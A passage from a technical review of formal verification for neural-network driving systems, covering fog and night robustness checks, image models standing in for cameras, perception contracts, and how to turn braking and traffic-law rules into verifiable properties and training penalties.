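If the check succeeds, the average error stays within the tolerance for any choice of strengths, even if the strength varies between positions. Each check takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as simulating the drive.

The table gives the largest distance from the lane centre in the simulated drives, followed by the result of the check. The clear column has no check result because deviation is measured from the clear image and is therefore zero there.

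| Network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only (5,152 ReLUs) | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, proved | Left the lane, not proved | Left the lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions (15,456) | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, proved | 0.26 m, proved | 0.16 m, proved |
| Arterial, clear images only (50,944) | 0.42 m | Left the lane, not proved | Left the lane, not proved | Left the lane, not proved |
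| Arterial, all conditions (101,888) | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, not proved | 0.30 m, not proved | 0.67 m, proved |

On the highway, all six results match the drives, including the prediction that a network trained without fog would handle fog. On the arterial, four of six match. The two mismatches are the fog and night results for the network trained on all conditions, which kept its lane although the check failed.

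The blends also showed that a partial condition can be harder than the full one, which a check of the rendered images alone would have missed. For the arterial network trained on clear images, the average error was 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, both within the limit. However, the error reached 1.01 times the tolerance at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun.

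### Weaknesses in the steering argument

The car left its lane on every lap in fog and low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate peaks, but the car drove in the full-strength conditions, and a weakness at 41% fog cannot make it leave its lane in 100% fog. The drives do show that a car can fail even when its average steering error is only 0.37 of the tolerance, so the average is not a reliable test of whether the car stays in its lane.

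The averaging may be the cause. The tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, while the average covers a lap of more than three minutes. If the network makes an error of ten times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions and none elsewhere, the average is 20/133, or 0.15, of the tolerance, and the check succeeds. By the same motion model, the car would be out of its lane after about 0.6 seconds. Errors in opposite directions also cancel. A network that turns too little in every bend drifts right in left-hand bends and left in right-hand ones, so its average error could be close to zero.

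The researchers used an average because their first test, which judged each network by its single worst image, rejected networks that drove well. An average over about two seconds of driving would match the derivation of the tolerance better than either their average or the worst-image test.

The check also measures only what the fog adds to the network's steering. The tolerance assumes the car starts in the middle of its lane, but the arterial network trained on all conditions already strays by 0.40 m in clear weather, leaving 0.27 m of the 0.668 m. This may explain why the table shows the car using the whole margin in low sun, where the check succeeded, but staying within 0.30 m at night, where it failed. A safety case should subtract the clear-weather error from the lane budget before calculating the tolerance.

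The agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than six out of six suggests, because the researchers fitted the 1.85 seconds to drives on that same highway. The arterial is the fairer test because they used the same value there unchanged. The highway results hold over a range of times in which the longest is 1.7 times the shortest, but the predicted failure in 41% fog is more sensitive to the exact value. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of the time, so shortening the 1.85 seconds by 0.02 seconds would bring the error of 1.01 back within the limit.

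Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so both predicted failures are untested. Whether they would occur also depends on how closely a blend resembles real fog. In the usual formula for fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance. Suppose the camera receives 90% of the light from the near road and 10% from the far road in full fog. In fog half as dense, it would receive 95% and 32%, but a half-strength blend gives 95% and 55%, which makes the far road much clearer than it should be. A half-strength blend of day and night is a double exposure that shows sunlight and headlights in the same picture.

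The researchers had tried that fog formula first. It reproduced the simulator's fog images fairly well, but they dropped it because the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog. An image can look right to a person and still be a poor substitute for rendered fog when testing the network. An engineer could easily check blends the same way, by rendering thinner fog in the simulator and comparing the network's steering on the blended and rendered images.

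Real photographs are harder to use. The researchers considered a public dataset that pairs bad-weather images with clear ones of the same places, but the images in each pair come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and traffic differ as well as the weather. They also left out rain, because the simulator draws it with a random element that two fixed images cannot represent. For now the method needs a simulator, so a safety case that uses it needs separate evidence that simulated fog affects the network as real fog does.

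The average is a sum with one term per position, so a tester can find the worst combination of ten strengths at each of 133 positions by running the network on ten images per position, 1,330 in total, and picking the worst at each. Ghalan and colleagues stress that there are 10¹³³ such combinations, more than anyone could drive or sample, but the tester doesn't need to try them all. The proof also covers the strengths between those ten, where a narrow peak could lie. This is a real advantage over testing, but a much smaller one than one would expect from the number of combinations.

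In the two cases where the network drove well but failed the check, the researchers found actual sequences of strengths for which the average error is 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. The failures are therefore not the result of loose bounds. In these sequences the strength can change completely within 14 m. Fog can be patchy, but rarely in such exact patterns, and a road does not change between day and night over such a short distance. Limiting how much the strength s can change between neighbouring positions would remove these cases and keep the realistic ones, but it would make the calculation harder.

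A result for one road is weak evidence about another. The researchers trained 16 more networks for the arterial, but none passed a stricter driving test, and every network that reached the fog stage failed there. Network size and image resolution did not explain the difference from the highway. The remaining explanation was the road itself, which has bends as tight as 22 m in radius, compared with 45 m on the highway. An ODD that includes both roads would need a separate check for each.

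### Replacing the camera with an image model

The steering study uses images taken at fixed positions and does not follow the car as it drifts. Following the car requires a model of what the camera would show from every position the car might reach. Several groups have trained a second network as this model, much like the image generator in the competition's cGAN benchmark. The second network turns the car's state, such as its distance from an obstacle, into an image. A verification tool then analyses the image model, the driving network and the car's motion as one closed loop with only a few inputs.

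The groups disagree about how the images should vary. Early versions generated them with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A GAN takes random inputs that make its images more varied. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, object that these inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what range they should cover. If the range is wide, the verification includes many images that the camera would never deliver. Their model has no random inputs and produces exactly one image for each state.

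The model was tested in the CARLA simulator on a car approaching a stopped vehicle from 6 to 8 m away at just over 6 m/s. With the model's images, the braking command differed from the command on the simulator's camera images by an average of 2.5% of full braking, compared with 12.3% with a GAN's images. The computed range of outcomes was about a quarter as wide as with the GAN. But the model has only one image per state, so it cannot represent changes in sun, rain or dirt, and the proof covers a single set of conditions.

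The training also penalised generated images that made the driving network brake differently than it did on the camera image. This improves accuracy in the features that affect braking but makes the image model specific to one driving network. In experiments, a very high penalty weight made the generated images much less accurate, while the braking commands stayed about right. Geng and colleagues conclude that such a model fits the controller rather than the camera. After an update to the driving network, a carmaker would have to check the image model again and probably retrain it.

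Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the variation in the images but give it a physical meaning. In their model, the car's state determines the image's geometry, and a few other inputs, such as lighting, change its appearance. An engineer can interpret the range of these inputs as a range of physical conditions.

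In the main test, a car must brake for a stationary obstacle. The driving network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image and sets the brakes 20 times a second. The researchers divide the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as proved only if the car stops safely from every state in it, for every image the model can produce.

| Image model | Proved | Unsafe start found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
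|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN from earlier work | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The previous best method had left 38% of the grey cells undecided. Much of the progress came from working backwards from the collision. The tool follows the car forwards for part of the braking, then shows that none of the states the car could have reached by that point leads to a crash.

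A complete analysis of a camera-based braking system is a considerable achievement, but the result applies only to images generated by the grey GAN. These score only 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulator's images, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues found that the GANs reproduce the average brightness but lose the structure of the scene. The new colour model is more faithful, scoring 0.823, but the analysis that uses it is unfinished, mainly because the team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells. They estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

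The colour result also uses a simpler driving network than the original benchmark, whose network estimates distance with attention layers, which are hard to bound. In about ten GPU-hours, the tool proved 120 cells for the simpler network and ten for the original type. The original type is more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the simpler network. A carmaker could therefore end up choosing a less accurate network because it is easier to verify, and a safety case would have to justify that choice.

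In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) start from recorded images instead of the car's state. They train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that here compresses each 80-by-64-pixel grey image into eight numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They sort the images by steering command and enclose the compressed versions of, for example, all right-turn images in one region. They then use α,β-CROWN to check that the driving network steers right for every image rebuilt from that region.

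For clean images, the tool proved all five properties for both driving networks, each in under a second. Checking the images pixel by pixel took roughly seven to ten times as long. When the images also varied in brightness by up to 20%, one of the networks no longer kept its steering within the required range for moderate turns in one direction.

The quick proofs are less informative than they appear because the formula for the right-turn region selects images on which the driving network itself steers right. Read literally, the property is that the network also steers right on images in between, which would hold even for a network that steers right where the road goes left. Using labels from the simulator's autopilot, which the researchers also recorded, would avoid this problem.

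The regions also leave out the unusual images that a safety engineer most needs to cover, because the researchers build the regions from samples within two standard deviations of the average. If the eight numbers varied independently and each followed a normal distribution, about 31% of images would have at least one number outside that range.

All these proofs apply to a car only if, for every state and condition in the ODD, the image model can produce an image that makes the driving network react as it would to the camera's image. Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that rebuilding an image changes the steering by at most a small amount, and aim for about 1%.

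As with rounding errors, a safety margin could cover the difference if the difference had a known upper limit. But the published figures are averages over test images, and an average error of 2.5% does not rule out a large error in the one situation where the car only just stops in time.

### Modelling the errors instead of the images

Many perception systems are too large for neural network verifiers. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes systems for landing aircraft and racing drones whose perception software is far beyond what these tools can handle. The alternative is to treat perception as a black box and describe only how large its errors can be.

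A perception contract does this with a relation between the true state and the estimate. A simple contract might require that the estimated distance to the car ahead is never off by more than 10 m, as in the margin for a guard in the previous section. A more detailed one could allow 1 m of error at close range and 10 m at long range. Established tools for control systems are enough to prove that the car is safe whenever perception satisfies the contract. Neural network verifiers cannot prove that perception does satisfy it, as Mitra and colleagues explain, because the contract refers to the true state and not to the image. The evidence for that claim has to come from measurements.

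Contracts can also help set the limits of an ODD. The engineer starts with a wide range of conditions and, if the measured errors are too large for the safety proof, narrows the range and tries again. According to Mitra and colleagues, researchers have used this procedure to find the light levels and sun angles at which an automatic landing system is safe. Another method in their survey assumes that perception may be wrong in any way, then calculates which sequences of estimates would keep the vehicle safe. The result can serve as a requirement for the network, something perception engineers usually lack.

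A fixed limit on the error is often unrealistic, since a detector will occasionally miss an object altogether. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore use detection probabilities in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They tested the method on a car in CARLA that brakes only in frames where a version of the YOLO11 detector recognises an obstacle.

They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count how often the detector succeeds in each. From each count they calculate a range for the true probability of success, wide enough that all the ranges are correct at once, with the chosen confidence. They then widen each range because the probability varies with distance within a bin. A program called a probabilistic model checker combines the ranges with the car's motion and calculates the lowest and highest possible probabilities of avoiding a collision.

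The data came from 500 approaches at 6 m/s, which produced 181,000 images. In a separate set of 500 braking runs from 50 m away at 20 m/s, the car crashed 330 times, so the true crash probability was probably between 62% and 70%. The calculated range included this interval for every bin width the researchers tried, while the range from an earlier method that used the measured detection rates without any margin never included it. This gives assessors a good reason to reject any perception model that makes no allowance for sampling error.

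It is less clear whether the method can support a claim about a good braking system. Bins 5 m wide would each hold about 4,300 images. Even if the detector never missed, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 0.17% per image, at 95% confidence for all 42 bins together. The real bound is higher, because each approach supplies eight or nine nearly identical images per bin. If only the 500 approaches count as independent, the bound rises to about 1.5%.

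An even more important assumption in the model is that the chance of a detection depends only on the current state, and that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. Under this assumption, with a miss rate of 10%, ten misses in a row would have a probability of one in ten billion. But if the detector misses one pedestrian in ten in every frame because of their clothing, the probability is one in ten. The experiment could not reveal such differences between obstacles, because the obstacle was always a red Toyota Prius.

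Cleaveland and colleagues also assume that their widening covers the true change in detection probability within each bin. They estimate this change by fitting a smooth curve to all the data, so a sudden drop, perhaps where the obstacle stands in the shadow of a bridge, could exceed the estimate.

### Checking the substitute for the camera

Every method in this section relies on a substitute for the real camera or for its errors, and each substitute can fail in its own way.

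| Substitute | What has to be true | How a team could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Blends of two renders | Real fog or dusk disturbs the steering no more than the worst blend | Render intermediate conditions and compare the steering, then repeat with camera images from a test track |
| Image model | For every state and condition, some generated image produces the same command as the camera image, within a known margin | Compare commands on new camera images, especially where the car only just stops |
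| Perception contract | The error stays within the contract throughout the ODD | Measure errors against surveyed positions in many conditions |
| Detection probabilities | The true probability lies in the stated range, and misses do not cluster beyond what the model allows | Record how long runs of missed frames last, with many kinds of obstacle |

All these tests use samples, so the safety case still contains a statistical argument. The proof reduces how much that argument has to cover. The team may need to measure only one relation, such as that between true and estimated distance, instead of recording enough complete drives to observe rare crashes.

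The measurements can also go out of date when the surroundings change. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for this. Suppose a team has built its error model in one city and wants to use the car in another. The team records new drives there and calculates how likely it is that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. The result combines a confidence level with a safety probability, for example 90% confidence that the car is safe with a probability of at least 99%. If the new city differs too much from the old one, the confidence level falls, and the team can see that its proof no longer applies.

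Peper and colleagues tried this on an artificial navigation task and on a simple simulated car that has to climb a hill, and the check reliably distinguished changed surroundings from unchanged ones. It needs recordings from the new surroundings, so a team cannot use it for weather in which they have never driven.

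## Expert knowledge in the properties to be proved

Somebody who understands braking, traffic law or road scenes has to write a property before a verification tool can prove anything. The highway condition derived with KeYmaera X came with a proof that obeying it prevents collisions, but most rules start as a sentence in a requirements document, such as "if the gap is shorter than the stopping distance, do not accelerate". Turning that sentence into a property takes several decisions, and a mistake in any of them can result in a correct proof of the wrong property.

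### One rule, step by step

The engineer first has to settle what the words mean. The gap could run from bumper to bumper, or start at a sensor a metre or two behind the front bumper. A stopping distance needs a reaction time and a braking rate. Suppose the car keeps its speed for one second and then brakes at 5 m/s². At a speed of v m/s, its stopping distance in metres is then

v + v²/10

This gives 120 m at 30 m/s and 200 m at 40 m/s. Suppose also that a small network receives the gap and the speed and requests an acceleration, with all three scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

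| Quantity | Range | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|
| Gap g, bumper to bumper | 0 to 200 m | x₀ = g / 200 |
| Own speed v | 0 to 40 m/s | x₁ = v / 40 |
| Requested acceleration a | −5 to 5 m/s² | y = (a + 5) / 10 |

In physical units, the property is that a ≤ 0 whenever g < v + v²/10. In the network's units it becomes:

for every x₀ and x₁ in [0, 1] with x₀ < 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₁², y ≤ 0.5

The limit for "do not accelerate" is 0.5. It could easily be set to 0 by mistake, but y = 0 is a request for full braking.

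The condition contains a square, like the highway condition, so the engineer can use straight lines as NCubeV does, with one line joining the ends of the curve in each of ten speed slices of 4 m/s. The curve bends upwards, so the lines lie above it, by at most 0.4 m of gap. Proving the property below the lines therefore also proves it below the curve. For speeds from 28 to 32 m/s, the tool searches for a counterexample that satisfies:

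0.7 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.8, 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1.4x₁ − 0.448, y > 0.5

If the verifier finds no counterexample in any of the ten slices, the network satisfies the rule. If it finds one, the engineer has to check it against the original curve, because the counterexample may lie where the rule does not apply, such as at 30 m/s with a gap of 120.2 m.

A counterexample can also show that the rule is wrong. Suppose the network has a third input, the speed of the vehicle ahead. The rule does not restrict that speed, so the property has to hold for all its values. A sensible network might command gentle acceleration at 30 m/s when a vehicle 100 m ahead is travelling at 35 m/s. That breaks the rule, which treats every vehicle ahead as stationary. The engineer would then have to restrict the rule to stationary obstacles or take the other vehicle's speed into account, as the highway condition does.

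Even after a successful proof, the safety case has to support everything the property takes for granted:

| Assumption | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | Brake tests, and an ODD that excludes ice |
| Braking starts within one second | Timing measurements on sensors, computer and brakes |
| The measured gap and speed are correct | Sensor tests, with a margin in the property |
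| The car's software divides by 200 and 40, as the property does | Code review and a check of the stored constants |
| The software reports an empty road as a gap of 200 m | The interface specification and tests |
| A y of 0.5 or less never makes the car speed up | Tests of the drive system, including downhill |

The property needs a margin for measurement errors. If the measured gap can be off by 2 m and the measured speed by 0.5 m/s, a car that measures its speed as 30 m/s may be travelling at 30.5 m/s and need 123.5 m to stop. The property then has to rule out acceleration at any measured gap below 125.5 m. The row about the empty road is needed because, if the software reported a missing vehicle as a gap of zero, a network that obeyed the rule could never set off on an empty road.

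### From metres to network inputs

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of linking a proof in physical terms to a proof about scaled numbers. A team may end up writing the same requirement three times, for the training software, the verifier and the proof about the rest of the car, with only human judgement to confirm that the three versions agree. Vehicle is a language for specifying neural networks in which an engineer writes the rule once, in metres, together with the scaling. A compiler then produces the queries for Marabou, the verifier from the parking study, and can turn the same text into a training signal.

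Their example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide in a changing crosswind. The network receives the current and previous measurements of the car's distance from the centre line, s₀ and s₁, and outputs a change c in sideways speed. If the drift stayed the same, the next position would be s₀ + (s₀ − s₁), or 2s₀ − s₁. The property is that the network corrects this to within 1.25 m of the centre:

|c + 2s₀ − s₁| < 1.25 whenever both measurements are within 3.25 m

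The wind can shift the car by up to 1 m more in each time step, and each measurement can be off by 0.25 m. The current measurement counts twice, so measurement errors add at most 0.75 m. The total is 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 m, which is half the width of the road. The car is therefore still on the road after the step and its next measurement is again within 3.25 m, so the same reasoning applies to every later step.

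This network's inputs are scaled from [−4, 4] to [0, 1]. Vehicle converts the limits of ±3.25 m to 0.09375 and 0.90625 in the queries it generates, and one half of the property becomes a search for inputs with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75. A vehicle engineer could check the version in metres in a minute but would probably not notice if the 2.75 were wrong.

Vehicle cannot prove more than Marabou can. The stopping-distance rule contains a squared term, so the compiler would report an error and explain which part of the rule is not linear, which helps when a specification runs to more than 300 lines. The engineer would still have to write the slices. Vehicle's types catch an input list of the wrong length, but they do not track physical units, so they would not catch gap and speed being swapped in the rule.

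Proof assistants handle the other half of the argument, that a car whose network has the property stays on the road. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, extended Vehicle from Agda to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the crosswind car safe for unlimited time in all four. They point out that researchers in the earlier work with KeYmaera X joined the proofs about the network and the car by hand. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also stores a digital fingerprint of the verified network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the overall proof fails, as an assessor would want after a software update.

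The proof assistant relies on Vehicle's report that the verifier succeeded, so a bug in Vehicle or the verifier could undermine the result. The developers have proved in Agda that the translation into verifier queries is correct, but when they described the tool, they had not proved the same for the export to proof assistants. In the 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues argue that a mismatch is unlikely because the language is small.

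A carmaker whose models brake at different rates would not want to rewrite the rule for each one. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, used the specification language Vehicle for a similar problem. Its specification leaves the patient data to be supplied at compilation and reads the scaling constants from the same kind of file that the training software uses. A braking rate could be supplied in the same way as the patient data.

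Some inputs have no natural scale. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use the example of a yes-or-no input stored as 1 or 0. Treating the two values separately is exact, but each input handled this way greatly increases the computation that verification needs, so most people let the input range over everything from 0 to 1. For an input that records whether the indicator is on, a proof over the whole range is valid because it includes both real cases. However, an engineer learns nothing about the car from a counterexample with the indicator at 0.4, because the real indicator is either on or off.

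### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Most verifiers read properties in VNN-LIB, the competition's format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists serious faults in the format's first version. It had no official grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It could describe only one network with one input and one output, and it could not specify whether numbers were exact or rounded.

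Version 2.0 allows several networks in one property, and two of them can be copies of the same network. An expert can therefore state, without using a stopping distance, that at the same speed a shorter gap must never lead to a higher requested acceleration. A counterexample is a pair of inputs with equal speeds for which the requested acceleration is higher at the shorter gap. The rule does not depend on the braking rate or the reaction time, so neither has to be listed as an assumption.

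Two networks can also have the same structure but different weights, as they do before and after retraining or quantisation. When a property declares this, the verifier can reuse results from one network for the other. Under version 1.0, people had to merge the networks into one file, so they verified a different file from the one in the product.

The number types declared in a property affect how the tool handles the rounding problems described earlier. Declaring 32-bit inputs and outputs requires the tool to reason about 32-bit arithmetic, while the type "real" allows it to calculate as if numbers were exact. Roy and colleagues accept that the second option may give unsound results, but the assumption is written in the file, where an assessor can find it.

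The format still depends on ONNX network files, whose operations have no formal definition. A working group formed in 2024 to define a safety-related subset of these operations, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date. The new version of VNN-LIB has nevertheless spread quickly. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification, although tools fell back to version 1.0 for constructs they did not support.

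Neither version lets an engineer write "for every input" directly. The file describes a counterexample, so the engineer has to negate the rule. The negation of "if the gap is short, do not accelerate" is "the gap is short and the car accelerates". An engineer could mistakenly write "the gap is long and the car accelerates", and the tool would then search for harmless behaviour.

### Traffic law as a set of properties

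Traffic codes contain much expert knowledge, but legislators wrote them for people. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to make these codes machine-readable. Many of these attempts use temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events, such as "a car facing a red light stops before it reaches the intersection".

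German law requires a "sufficient" distance from the vehicle ahead. Maierhofer and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, turned this into a formula with the help of lawyers, using court decisions and the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading. At 108 km/h, or 30 m/s, that is 54 m, less than half the stopping distance of 120 m. The rule of thumb makes sense only if the vehicle ahead also needs some distance to stop, so an engineer would be wrong to treat the legal distance as protection against a stationary obstacle.

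The legal version is easier to verify because it is already linear and needs no slices. The legal distance is half the speedometer reading, or 1.8 times the speed in m/s, so for the small network "do not accelerate when closer than the legal distance" becomes y ≤ 0.5 whenever x₀ < 0.36x₁.

Rules that extend over time do not fit this pattern. The red-light rule concerns a sequence of decisions, so no single output of the network shows whether the car will stop. Verifying compliance requires a closed-loop analysis, or a monitor that checks each planned path before the car follows it. Much of the work in the survey builds rules into a planner or a monitor and does not prove anything about a network. For example, Rizaldi and colleagues wrote rule checkers in Isabelle/HOL and proved them correct, so that a programming error cannot cause the checkers to miss a violation.

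A property has to include the exceptions to the traffic rule it expresses. For example, drivers may not cross a solid line, except carefully to get round a stalled vehicle. For a network that picks manoeuvres, the property would be that it never chooses to cross when the line is solid and no stalled vehicle is ahead. If the network has no input that distinguishes a stalled van from a queue at a traffic light, nobody can state the exception. The team then has to either add that input or prove the strict rule and accept that the car will wait behind the van.

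Some researchers use language models to extract rules from the legal text. Manas and colleagues warn that these models can invent rules or get exceptions wrong, and consider it safer for legal experts to write the rules in restricted English that a program translates in a fixed way. Even then, researchers usually cover only part of a legal code, such as motorway driving, and the result applies to one jurisdiction.

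Companies are starting to sell this kind of evidence. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* reports that Ignite by Forvia Hella, an automotive software venture, and Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung-owned firm, are building a service that translates traffic laws into machine-readable rules and checks a car's decisions against them. Ignite says that manufacturers can use the output as "deterministic evidence" for European type approval. The checks may well be deterministic, but the service is based on simulation, so a safety case should count its output as testing that covers only the simulated situations.

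### Rules about what an image shows

Nobody can write a rule such as "a head and legs imply a person" in terms of pixels. But a network that detects people may compute something corresponding to legs in its inner layers, even if its output never includes legs. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, looked for such concepts in two existing detectors and used them to check the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person.

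The method leaves each detector unchanged and attaches small models to its inner layers, one each for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. Each model learns from labelled photographs to mark the pixels that show its body part. For every pixel, the method then compares the score a for "body part" with the detector's score b for "person".

The comparison uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one version, the truth of "if body part, then person" is 1 − a + ab, where a is the score for the body part and b is the score for "person". A pixel that scores 0.9 for "leg" and 0.2 for "person" gives 0.28, a clear violation. A pixel that scores 0.55 and 0.45 gives 0.70. Ordinary logic with a cut-off at 0.5 would treat the two violations as equally serious.

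The researchers tested how well low truth values reveal people the detector missed. For the smaller detector, EfficientDet D1, they report that the method can flag at least 98% of the faulty images, with at least 60% of its alarms correct. A monitor that raised an alarm on every image would perform similarly, since it would catch all the faulty images and the paper's other scores suggest that just under 60% of its alarms would be correct. At a stricter setting, at least 95% of the method's alarms were correct, but it found only about a tenth of the faulty images. That could still be worthwhile because the check takes very little computation.

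The method also helped the researchers find patterns in the errors. EfficientDet sometimes missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, while the larger detector, Mask R-CNN, seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. A safety team could add such findings to its hazard analysis. Schwalbe and colleagues use the word "verification" in their title but prove nothing about images outside the test set, and they say their method has the limitations of any check based on data.

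Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) attempted proofs in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. They took the concepts from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to score how well a text fits an image. They averaged CLIP's representations of several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a direction that stands for "metallic". They then fitted a linear map from an inner layer of an image classifier to CLIP's representation, which let them state properties such as "whenever the classifier answers 'truck', the image matches 'wheels' more than 'ears'".

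Everything after the inner layer is linear in this classifier, so each check is a linear program that takes at most a few seconds. The checks are fast because they leave out most of the network. The input set is a box of values in the inner layer, and the proof does not show which photographs produce values in that box. Many of those values may not correspond to any photograph.

The researchers found that the properties held only in small regions, much as with local robustness. Two of the eleven boxes for trucks satisfied every property, but each box contained only a single point, like the input sets in the parking study. The linear map also explains only about 79% of the variation in CLIP's representation. In one case the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane, but the classifier's values still indicated a ship after they were mapped to CLIP's representation.

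Since VNN-LIB 2.0 gives access to hidden layers, an engineer could combine the two approaches. The small leg model would become part of the property, and the tool would try to prove that for every blend of a clear and a foggy image, the network detects a person whenever the leg score is high. Manginas and colleagues, cited in the survey, already pass bounds through a network and the logical rules that follow it. Production detectors are probably still too large for tight bounds, but the property would at least be relevant to a hazard analysis.

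### Objections to expert rules

The concept detector is itself an unverified network, which is a serious objection because a poor detector can make a rule trivially true. If the leg detector never detects a leg, "a leg implies a person" holds for every image. In Schwalbe and colleagues' study, the ankle areas marked by two detectors overlapped the true areas by only 13% and 6%. Large vision-language models do not remove the problem. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) points out that they are prone to hallucinations and proposes a repeatable way to measure how many they produce in perception tasks.

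Mangal and colleagues reply that people can validate concepts statistically and should leave out those that the model represents badly. They tried to prove only relations that held for more than 95% of the training images. This is reasonable, but developers then have to treat the concept detector in the safety case like a sensor with a measured error rate. They should also report how often each rule's condition was met in the tests, so that an assessor can spot a rule that is true only because its condition was never met.

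Experts can also contradict each other without noticing. For example, one highway rule may require braking for a car ahead while another requires accelerating for a car behind. No network can satisfy both at once, so every candidate will fail verification. The team can detect such conflicts before training by using a solver to check whether any input leaves no permitted output. This check involves no network and is usually easy. Manas and colleagues describe resolving conflicts with "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance, for example by putting collision avoidance above staying in the middle of the lane. The team then adds a condition to the lower-ranked property to exclude cases where the higher-ranked one takes precedence.

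Incomplete rules are harder to deal with, because no solver can find a hazard missing from the hazard analysis. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that anatomical rules that assume typical bodies could lead to unfair safety guarantees, which might cover people with missing limbs less well than others.

A property can be useful without describing everything the network should do. If experts could write all of that down, a programmer could implement the rules directly and nobody would need a network. The stopping-distance rule applies to about 37% of all combinations of gap and speed in the example, and even there it allows any braking rate. In the remaining 63% it allows every output. Within these limits, the network can learn smooth and efficient driving from examples.

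A network can also satisfy the rule and still drive badly, for example by always braking as hard as possible or by holding 30 m/s with a stationary lorry 10 m ahead. A second property could require braking at short gaps, and a third could forbid hard braking on an empty road. For behaviour between those limits, the evidence for good driving has to come from tests, simulation and guards.

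## Experiments with expert knowledge in training

Engineers can train a network on a rule, such as the one on stopping distance, as well as on examples, hoping that it will then pass verification. If the verifier still finds a counterexample, they train the network further and run the verifier again. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) describes this cycle as "continuous verification", in which training and proof use the same formula.

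Supporters of training with expert rules hope that the network will break the rules less often, that a tool can more easily prove it obeys them, and that the car will be safer. Each benefit needs its own evidence, because a network can obey a rule in every test and still be too hard to verify, and a rule may have little effect on accidents even if the network is proved to obey it.

The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), from the German research project KI Wissen ("AI knowledge"), covers ways to write knowledge down for a machine, combine it with learning and check that the result conforms to it. The simplest way to combine knowledge with learning is to penalise the network during training for breaking a rule.

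### A penalty for breaking a rule

Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower a number called the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. A team can add a term for the rule:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

The factor λ sets how much weight the rule gets. The penalty has to shrink gradually as the network gets closer to satisfying the rule, because training follows the slope of the penalty and a yes-or-no verdict has no slope. The stopping-distance rule limits the scaled acceleration y to 0.5 when the gap is too short, so a suitable penalty is max(0, y − 0.5). For example, at 30 m/s a gap of 100 m is 20 m too short. In that situation, a network that outputs y = 0.62, which is an acceleration of 1.2 m/s², incurs a penalty of 0.12.

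Rules about labels need a differentiable logic, which replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on scores between 0 and 1. Take the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once, and a network that gives red a score r of 0.7 and green a score g of 0.6. Three common logics give different penalties:

| Logic | Penalty | Value | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller of r and g | 0.60 | Lowers green only |
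| Łukasiewicz | r + g − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.30 | Lowers both equally |
| Product | r × g | 0.42 | Lowers both, green slightly more |

None of these penalties depends on the light's true colour. If the light is green, the Gödel penalty pushes the network towards the wrong answer, and only the prediction loss counteracts this. The network can also avoid all three penalties by scoring both colours zero. According to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), it is unclear which logic suits this kind of training best.

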